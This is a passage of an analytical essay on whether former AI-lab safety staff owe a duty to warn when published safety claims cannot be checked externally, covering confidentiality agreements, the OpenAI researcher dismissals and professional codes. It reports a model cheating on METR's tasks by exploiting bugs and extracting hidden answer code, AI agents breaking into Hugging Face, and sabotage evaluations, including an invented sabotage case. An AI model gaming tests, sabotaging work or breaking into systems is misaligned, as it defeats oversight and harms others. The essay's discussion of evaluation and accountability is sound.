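# Former employees' duty to warn when a developer's safety claims cannot be checked from outside

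## What a former safety employee knows, has promised and may owe

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test those systems for dangerous behaviour and publish some of the results. The staff who run the tests see much more than the company publishes, and sometimes one of them leaves believing that a published safety claim is weaker than it looks. Whether that person owes anyone a warning is a question of professional ethics that engineers and accountants have long faced in other forms. It is harder in AI because almost nobody outside the company can test the claim, so a listener who hears both sides cannot tell which is right.

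Writers on whistleblowing generally count former employees as potential whistleblowers. The definition quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers former as well as current members of an organisation, and the disclosure of immoral as well as illegal practices. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. The figure is that high partly because people tend to call an outsider who exposes a company a journalist or a critic. There is also a practical reason, which is that the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to see what is dangerous about it, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

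### What a safety evaluation produces

A safety evaluation is a test or study that a developer uses to judge whether a system is dangerous or its safeguards work. In a common form, staff have the model attempt many tasks, and a person or a grading program marks each attempt (a "run") as a pass or a failure. The evaluation produces a score, along with transcripts, grading rules, and a record of how long each run could last and which version of the model was tested. Staff also throw out some runs, and they usually disagree about what the results mean.

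The public mostly gets the score, which developers publish in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its training, tests and safeguards. OpenAI released the long *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) alongside a summary of its main points, *Safety overview* (2026). The overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside readers learn this ratio but cannot repeat the simulation. A card can also change after release. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

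Cards also leave things out. Some report that a model scores "above human average" without specifying which humans, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, and some offer no human comparison at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting proposal, asks developers whether they left any evaluations of earlier versions unreported, and whether the published results came from a version other than the one they released. A former evaluator may well be able to answer both questions from memory.

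### Four reasons why outsiders cannot check a claim

An external check is a test of a safety claim by someone the developer does not control, who has enough access to find out if the claim is false. Four obstacles can prevent such a check, and what a former employee can contribute depends on which one is present.

*The test is private.* The developer wrote the tasks and doesn't publish them, often for good reasons. A published test can leak into the next model's training data, and a test of dangerous knowledge may itself contain some of that knowledge. OpenAI built the "Production Benchmarks" in Astra's card from difficult conversations on its own services, choosing cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, since its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. Only people who have seen the questions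 can tell what a high score on such a test means. An independent benchmark, a standard test that someone other than the developer owns and scores, would allow comparison between companies, but only if one exists for the danger in question.

An outsider may have an excellent test but no access to the model it is meant for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester put questions to the model and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens all of them and lets the tester retrain the model. Outside evaluators (organisations separate from the developer that test its systems or examine its records) often get black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Two of them had less than a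 week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Waiting for the public release does not solve the problem, because the released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can keep the number of runs too small for statistical analysis.

An outsider who has both a test and the model still cannot find out how the developer ran its own evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. They add that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, so publishing everything is not an obvious solution.

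A case from early 2026 shows some of what a developer's non-public records can contain. Anthropic argued in a public report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the argument using non-public material, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion and thought that the removed passages would not have taught the public much. But Anthropic also told METR privately that there were methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and that the model probably performs worse at this than the published result suggests. Although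 the mistake had made the model look more dangerous than it was, learning of it left METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the report's other experiments. That seems the right reaction, but only people who knew about the mistake could revise their view in this way.

*Experts have no agreed measure.* In this case, outsiders could not check the safety claim even if the developer gave them full access. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as nascent, and current tests as generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In June 2026, a single set of test runs showed how widely experts can disagree.

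METR (2026) tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that the model completes successfully half of the time, not how long the model can keep running. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

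| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

There is an argument for each row. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, which favours the top row. But it has shown some kind of skill, for which the top row gives no credit. Discarding the runs counts them as neither successes nor failures, but it left METR without data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other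 scores that OpenAI had shared.

The main difficulty in this case was the lack of an agreed measure, not a lack of access. METR had the final model, a second version that it calls "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. If a company had published the 11.3 figure and a former employee had told a newspaper that the real figure was over 270, both would have been describing the same runs, and neither would have been lying. A former employee can supply a missing fact when the test is private or the records are closed, but when there is no agreed measure, her account is closer to a well-informed opinion.

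### What the employee has signed

A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to reveal non-public information learned at work. For employees, the obligation normally continues after the job ends, either for a fixed number of years or for as long as the information stays secret. Outside evaluators sign these agreements too. METR tested Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information.

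A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. An evaluator who calls a public system card careless may breach the clause without revealing anything confidential. Mentioning the time limit on an unpublished test in neutral terms disparages no one, but it may breach the confidentiality agreement. Releasing a former employee from one of these obligations therefore does not release them from the other.

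Non-disparagement clauses can last for life. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, which he says forbids any criticism forever. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the post-employment part for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

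Trade-secret law applies even if an employee has signed nothing. It protects business information for as long as it stays secret, provided that the information is valuable because competitors lack it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method easily qualifies, while a bare failure rate is a weaker case, though a company could argue that the rate reveals something about the method. Companies do have a legitimate interest in this protection. Bullock and Arnold, who favour strong protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled staff hand important technical secrets to competitors.

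Equity conditions give departing employees a financial reason to accept a company's terms. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units that "vest", or become the employee's own, over some years. A company can make the holder's rights depend on signing further terms at departure, as OpenAI in effect did until May 2024, when NBC Los Angeles reported its reversal. Such a condition matters for as long as the person holds the equity and cannot freely sell it, which at a private company may be for years after they leave.

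An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It usually still applies after the employee leaves, because many disputes begin with a departure. The clause does not restrict speech, but arbitration hearings are normally closed, so a dispute over whether a warning broke a contract may be hidden from the people the warning concerned.

It is uncertain whether a court or an arbitrator would enforce any of these terms against a genuine safety warning, but Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a person from speaking even if the lawsuit would fail.

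### An invented example

In an invented case, a developer reports in a system card that its new model failed 2 of 1,000 runs of a private sabotage test. In each run the model does a long piece of engineering work, and it fails if it secretly damages that work. A former evaluator, who has since left the company, knows that her colleagues stopped the 1,000 runs before the model had finished, and that when the team let 100 runs go to their full length, the model failed 9. The card omits both facts. She kept no documents, and she signed a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause.

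The published rate is 0.2% and the rate she remembers is 9%, or 45 times as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method because it suits small counts, are about 0.05% to 0.7% for the published figure and about 5% to 16% for hers, so they are far from overlapping. Other explanations are harder to rule out. The team may have picked harder tasks for the long runs, or used an earlier version of the model that the company later repaired. A longer run also gives a model more opportunities to do harm, and there is no standard length for a sabotage test.

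The developer's sentence is literally true, which makes the case awkward. Bullock and Arnold discuss a cruder hypothetical, in which a company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks and publicly misrepresents the test results. Even there, they consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The developer in the present case has only left something out. Outsiders can use its model once it is on sale, but they have neither the test nor the records, and the one person willing to tell them about the long runs has no proof. Under the philosopher Richard De George's well-known theory of whistleblowing, she may therefore have no duty to disclose. His evidence condition makes disclosure a duty only if the whistleblower holds documents that would convince an impartial observer.

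### Permission, protection and two kinds of duty

People who discuss a case like hers tend to run together four things that can come apart.

She has *permission to speak* if no contract or law forbids it, or if the company has released her. On the facts above, she has probably given up that permission, at least on paper.

A former employee has *legal protection for speaking* if the law forbids retaliation against her or overrides her contract. A disclosure that the law protects in this way is called a protected disclosure. A rule against dismissal does little to help someone who has already left. She needs a defence against a lawsuit or the loss of her equity. Protection can also depend on whom she tells. The law may protect a report to an official channel but not a public warning that contains the same facts. An official channel is a recipient that the company or the law designates for concerns,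 such as a board committee or a regulator. A public warning is a statement of danger addressed to the public directly or through the press.

A former employee has a *moral duty* to warn if it would be wrong for her to keep quiet, and a *legal duty* if the law would penalise her silence. Many countries, for example, penalise doctors who fail to report suspected child abuse. A law that only bars retaliation does not create a legal duty to warn.

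These are mostly independent of one another. A law can protect a disclosure that a contract forbids. A former employee can be free to speak, and safe in doing so, without having a moral duty to speak. She might also have a moral duty to break a promise but no legal protection if she does. Policy documents do not always address these issues together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, recommends attention to whistleblower protections but deliberately leaves aside how they interact with non-disclosure agreements, even though it calls that interaction essential to designing such policy.

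Most of the disagreement about the evaluator is over moral duty, and there are four views. One is that her promise of confidentiality still binds her, so she should take the 9 failures to an official channel, not to the public. Another, based on professional codes in engineering and computing, is that her obligation to protect the public comes before her obligation to the company, and that she must warn if nobody inside will act. Defenders of a right to warn think she may speak and nobody should punish her for it, but she has no general duty to take the risk. The last view is that the duty belongs to the developer and outside evaluators, who could open the records and rerun the test at full length, and that much less should be expected of one person who left with no documents.

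## The view that confidentiality binds and concerns belong in official channels

People who hold this view want the former evaluator to report the 9 failures through an official channel, because a private report can reach people who are able to open the records and order a new test, and it does less damage if she turns out to be wrong. Confidentiality clauses in professional codes also support this view, but it does not depend on them.

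### Why the promise might outlast the job

The simplest argument for this view is that the former employee promised confidentiality. She made the promise before she had seen any results, and in return the company paid her and showed her things it would not otherwise have shown her. She keeps the money and the knowledge after she resigns, so it would be odd if she could cancel her side of the bargain by leaving. A promise that lapsed on resignation would also give the company very little protection, since anybody can resign.

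The strength of this argument depends on how the company got the promise. The argument is strong when a well-paid researcher signs a confidentiality agreement before starting work. It is much weaker when the company presents a non-disparagement clause on her last day and makes her sign to keep her vested equity, because she has already earned that equity. Nor can her agreement with the company settle what she owes the people who rely on the system card, since they never agreed to her silence and got nothing for it. Defenders can answer that an official channel lets her keep the promise and still do something for those people, which is a good answer if the channel works.

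A second argument is that revealing the details of an evaluation can do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security, and prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. A way to get round a safeguard is equally useful to an attacker whether a current or a former employee describes it. The danger fades, though, once the company repairs the safeguard or withdraws the model. Some details are also much more dangerous than others. The text of a sabotage task might help somebody build a model that passes it, but knowing that a team stopped its runs early would hardly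 help an attacker.

A single employee also sees only part of the record. OpenAI advises staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions where possible, because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". The evaluator might not know that another team repeated the long runs on the released model and found nothing. This argument gets stronger after she leaves, because she can no longer check internal records or ask a colleague.

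False alarms also become more likely when many people hold partial knowledge and each decides alone whether to go public. Suppose 20 former employees know something about a test, the company's published claim is sound, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is misleading. If their errors are independent and everyone who reaches that conclusion goes public, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Former colleagues probably make similar mistakes, which would lower the figure, but the decision still falls to whoever is most alarmed. In principle, an official who can question all 20 can correct for this.

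Having seen only part of the record is a good reason for a former employee to ask questions first and to be frank about the gaps, but it is a weaker reason to say nothing to anyone. Outsiders have even less of the record than she does, and if all 20 people keep quiet because each saw only a part, nobody will put the parts together.

The last argument is that a company whose confidences leak will tell its remaining staff and outside evaluators less, even if the person who leaked has already left. Companies do seem to think this way. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but kept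 its models' internal design, or architecture, off limits. This was a loss, because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how dangerous a model is.

The harm from one more leak is hard to estimate, because companies have commercial reasons to restrict outsiders even if nobody has ever leaked. Punishing people for contact with outsiders can also stop the conversations that confidentiality is supposed to protect, and three former OpenAI researchers think this has happened.

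### The dismissals at OpenAI

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had allowed the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Balesni had been pressing AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets people monitor what the model is doing. Wang had signed a call for an international effort to slow AI development.

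On 1 September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to the *Journal*'s account, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had brought him in to help read the logs of the attack. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

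OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

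The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a reason orally but put nothing in writing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that the reasons differed.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public response on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
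| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, and had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | As for Korbak |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened a message by mistake and told the executive within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI's account has some support in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lists the use of non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Some of the researchers may have broken this rule by using Signal, even if every message was harmless. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three reply that they acted within the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Both accounts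 could be true, because a company may tolerate a practice for months even though its rules forbid it. Staff then cannot tell when the company will start to enforce those rules.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or what the wider breach of trust was. Nobody has established that anything confidential reached Greenblatt, and both he and the researchers deny being the news site's source. The deleted messages might have settled part of this, in either direction. Nor is it clear whether the researchers' criticism of the company played any part in the decision. OpenAI's denial is not much evidence because, as Understanding AI observes, a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. Somebody who had leaked a secret would also have good reason to deny it.

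In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Later that month the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, still left open whether the dismissals were justified.

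The three researchers deny having disclosed anything confidential while they worked at OpenAI, so the case tests the duty to warn less directly than it tests whether staff can rely on contacts the company has approved. Colleagues who don't know which account is true have to allow for the possibility that three people in positions of trust broke OpenAI's rules, giving it reason to become more careful, and for the possibility that the three lost their jobs despite keeping confidences and talking to people they were supposed to talk to. Korbak reports that some colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This report comes from one side of the dispute, but such fear is to be expected when a company dismisses people without explaining what was allowed. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

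OpenAI put some rules in writing on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. The evaluator Apollo Research may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff may find these clear limits easier to work with than unwritten norms, but the limits also leave OpenAI in control of much of what employees' statements can contribute to a published report.

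All three researchers criticised the new arrangements. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised them access like an employee's. On a strict reading of a confidentiality agreement, even this remark might be a breach, because it described something he had seen at work. Yet it would be of no use to an attacker and little use to a competitor, and Reuters had reported on such negotiations the month before. In a case like this, the objection to speaking publicly rests almost entirely on the promise of confidentiality, because there is little reason to expect harm.

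### What published policies offer people who have left

A company that expects former employees to use its official channels should make those channels available to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, asks whether former employees and contractors have fewer reporting channels, fewer issues they can report, or less protection from retaliation than current staff.

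OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers "OpenAI Personnel", defined as employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else providing services to the company. Former employees appear only in the appendix for the European Union, which extends the policy's protections to them where EU whistleblower law requires it. Elsewhere, the policy guarantees them none of the three things in the survey. The company might well accept a former employee's report through its anonymous Integrity Line, but she would have no written assurance about what happened next. Her confidentiality agreement, by contrast, explicitly applies to her as a former employee.

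Current staff have considerably more options and protections. They can report anonymously, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. They can also go to outside authorities without telling the company first. The policy mentions Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The policy does not treat public warnings the same way. According to its EU appendix, the law may protect disclosure to the media only in limited circumstances, such as after an authority has failed to act in time.

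In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It found that the policy wholly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the previous version. But it could not tell how independent the compliance team was, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond what the law already required. AIWI also cited research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But if most whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases no matter how safe internal reporting is.

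Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI notes that it is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members". Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists channels for third parties, including an email address for users who find safety problems and a form for security flaws. A former employee could presumably use these too, but they do not seem designed for reporting that a system card left out an unfavourable result.

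Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy when AIWI assessed them in January 2026. Google said in November that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, but this gives former employees no definite way to raise theirs. One company, which The Information does not name, sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

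### When the company runs the channel

Suppose the invented evaluator's former employer has a policy like OpenAI's and agrees to hear her. The compliance team would review her report with relevant experts. Under OpenAI's policy, such a review aims to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, a decision with sufficient information, and it is not a formal investigation. If the senior staff who approved the system card knew about the 100 long runs, the reviewers could correctly conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the matter. Nobody would have broken a rule, and the card would still give a failure rate of 0.2%.

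The hardest problem for this view is that the people who receive the report work for the company whose claim is in doubt, and may have helped to write that claim. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

There is some evidence that internal reports fail. According to the House Democrats, who cite the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. At Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch says he objected to his lifetime non-disparagement clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and nothing changed. Nine days after he and another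 former employee made the clause public, Google promised not to enforce it, IBTimes UK reports. The timing does not prove that publicity made the difference, but it is hard to believe that it played no part. Neither case shows how often internal reports succeed, since a company that quietly fixes a problem rarely makes the news.

Defenders can reply that regulators and independent board committees are also official channels, and that neither answers to the managers who approved the claim. This reply works only if these bodies can also assess a technical claim, and their strengths in doing so differ.

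A board committee can order staff to rerun the sabotage test at full length, using the company's own model and computers, and in the invented case it should. Getting the report to the committee is harder. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI found no direct route for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. The board's record is also mixed. When it commissioned an investigation of Altman after trying to remove him in 2023, employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, reportedly for leaking. He says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. That dispute resembles the one in 2026 and is no easier to resolve from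 outside.

A regulator is more independent but has less information. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents involving its agents. According to Inc. Russia, the suit accuses the company of running dangerous tests without adequate protection and misleading consumers about the reliability of its technology, and asks the court to order changes in how it tests its models. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that all large developers face similar risks. The suit shows that a state law officer is willing to bring a technical case. But a break-in leaves traces on other people's servers, which a failure rate in a private test does not, and OpenAI had itself published a report on the Hugging Face attack. An investigator would have to know that the long runs existed before asking for the records, and the evaluator could tell the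 investigator about them even without providing documents.

Finding out that a team cut 1,000 runs short mostly requires getting the logs. Deciding whether 9 failures in 100 longer runs make a model too dangerous to sell is much harder, and a legal power to demand records will not create an agreed measure. A board or a regulator could hire specialists, but they may face the same obstacles. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

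The view therefore gives the evaluator good reason to start with official channels, but weaker reason to stop there. Even the AI employees who called in 2024 for a right to warn the public accepted part of it. In their open letter, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI staff outline key measures to address AI risks*, they agreed to use official channels first, provided that an adequate process existed for reporting anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. No company policy described above offers the last of these. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information, but those experts cannot access a developer's records. An evaluator who starts with the company would also need to know how long to wait. OpenAI commits to giving people who report misconduct an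 update within 30 days in most cases, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns.

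## The view that professional codes create a duty to warn

Professional codes in engineering and computing also steer people towards reporting inside the organisation first, but they put the public ahead of the employer, so the former evaluator's duty may go further. The codes solidly support a duty to report but give less support to a public warning. The main rulings on the conflict with confidentiality are about buildings, which a second engineer can inspect.

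Four codes are relevant to her case. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) addresses its code to all computing professionals, including non-members. IEEE, a professional body rooted in electrical engineering, has a much shorter code for its own members. The two organisations also wrote a joint code for software engineers, published as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* and called the Software Engineering Code below. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has a code for engineers of all kinds, revised in July 2019.

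| Code | Whom to tell about a danger | Does the public count as a recipient? | Does confidentiality cover former employers? | What prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Leaders first, then possibly others | Perhaps for the danger, but not for confidential details | Not mentioned, but the duty has no end date | The public good, though confidential evidence may go only to "appropriate authorities" |
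| IEEE | Nobody specified | Not excluded | No clause on employers' secrets | Public safety |
| Software Engineering Code | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | Neither named nor excluded | Not mentioned, but the duty has no end date | The public interest |
| NSPE | The employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | Not named | Yes, expressly | Public safety, as NSPE's ethics board reads the code |

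### Danger and secrecy in the texts

Clause 1.2 of ACM's code requires computing professionals to report any signs of risk that might lead to harm. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. This wording leaves the decision to the professional, who must first assess the situation carefully, because a capricious or misguided report can itself do harm. Clause 1.7 is stricter, and lifts the duty of confidentiality only if the information is evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the ACM code. The exception for breaches of the code could help the evaluator, since the developer may not have broken any law. Clause 1.3 treats a deliberately misleading claim as a violation, so a system card that leaves out the long runs may violate the code if the company meant to mislead.

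Even then, clause 1.7 allows her to disclose the "nature or contents" of the information only to appropriate authorities. Read literally, this stops her from telling a newspaper even that an unfavourable result exists. ACM does not explain how this restriction fits with clause 2.5, under which evaluators owe objective and credible evaluations to the public as well as to their employers. The code's preamble makes the public good paramount, so perhaps the restriction should give way in an extreme case. But ACM also warns that the code is not an algorithm, and it does not say what would count as an extreme case.

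The Software Engineering Code handles the conflict more neatly. Clause 1.04 requires an engineer to disclose any actual or potential danger that she reasonably believes to be associated with software "or related documents", which clearly include a system card. Clause 2.05 requires her to keep confidential information private only where this is consistent with the public interest and the law. Under this code she never had a duty to keep a secret that harms the public, so she does not need to show that anybody broke a rule. But she has to judge the public interest herself, and the company will probably judge it differently.

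Under clauses 6.12 and 6.13 of the same code, an engineer who finds significant violations should first speak to the people involved, and go to the appropriate authorities if that is clearly impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. The IEEE-CS/ACM Joint Task Force, which wrote the code, counted both among its whistle-blowing clauses, but neither mentions the press.

Members of IEEE agree to hold public safety paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". The code does not specify whom they should tell, and it has no clause on employers' secrets. It is risky to read these omissions as permission to tell anyone, because the code is so short that its drafters may have left such details to other rules. Members also promise not to injure other people's reputations or employment by false or malicious actions, and a reckless warning might break that promise.

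Of the four codes, only NSPE's mentions former employers. Clause III.4 forbids engineers to disclose, without consent, confidential information about the business affairs or technical processes of "any present or former client or employer", and it has no exception. Clause II.1.c also protects employers' information, but it allows disclosures that the law or the code authorises or requires. Clause II.1.a might require such a disclosure. It obliges engineers to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property.

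NSPE also treats records and notes that refer exclusively to an employer's work as the employer's property. The invented evaluator followed this rule when she left without documents. On De George's theory, an engineer who leaves her employer's records behind may therefore have less of a duty to warn than one who takes them.

Leaving a company changes little under the other codes. ACM's clause 2.3 requires professionals to follow the policies of organisations to which they belong. The evaluator has left, so the clause does not oblige her to follow the company's policy on internal reporting. Under clause 1.3, she should still honour her commitments, which would include the confidentiality agreement.

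### The evaluator's position under each code

Suppose the evaluator has reported the 9 failures to the company, waited, and heard nothing. Under IEEE's code, she should disclose the danger promptly, and nothing in it rules out going to the press. Under the Software Engineering Code, she must tell an appropriate person or authority. That person could be an outside evaluator with access to the model, who may be more useful to her than an official without access. Under ACM's code, she may give the figures to a regulator if the omission broke a law, a company rule or the code, but not to a newspaper.

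Her position under NSPE's code depends on what happened before she left. If she objected to the system card and her managers overruled her, and if the model endangers life or property, she must notify an appropriate authority. If she never raised the matter while she worked there, nobody overruled her, so clause II.1.a as worded does not apply, though clause III.4 still does. Two evaluators with the same knowledge could then have opposite obligations, with the lighter one falling to the evaluator who stayed silent. NSPE can hardly have intended this, and its ethics board has read clause II.1.a more broadly.

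The codes also differ in how serious a danger must be. ACM and IEEE have a low threshold, covering risks that "might" cause harm, and the evaluator's figures meet it. If the test rates carried over to ordinary use and each job were independent, a customer who gave the model 10 long jobs would have about a 2% chance of at least one act of sabotage at the published rate, and about a 61% chance at the rate she remembers. The rates probably do not carry over, because testers tend to choose tasks that might provoke sabotage. A test result alone is less likely to satisfy NSPE's clause about danger to life or property, and the developer could fairly reply that no customer has reported any damage.

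No code specifies how long a former employee should wait for the company to answer. Every code except IEEE's also assumes that an appropriate authority exists. Unsafe wiring can be reported to the local building department, but the nearest equivalents for a sabotage test are a board committee or a state law officer, and neither has an agreed standard to apply.

ACM's code comes closest to addressing this lack of an agreed measure. Clause 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its operators must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Clause 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure and gives computing professionals a duty to ensure that somebody develops standards of care where none exist. The evaluator could argue for a standard run length in sabotage tests, which would do part of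 what the code expects without revealing anything.

### Rulings on dangerous buildings

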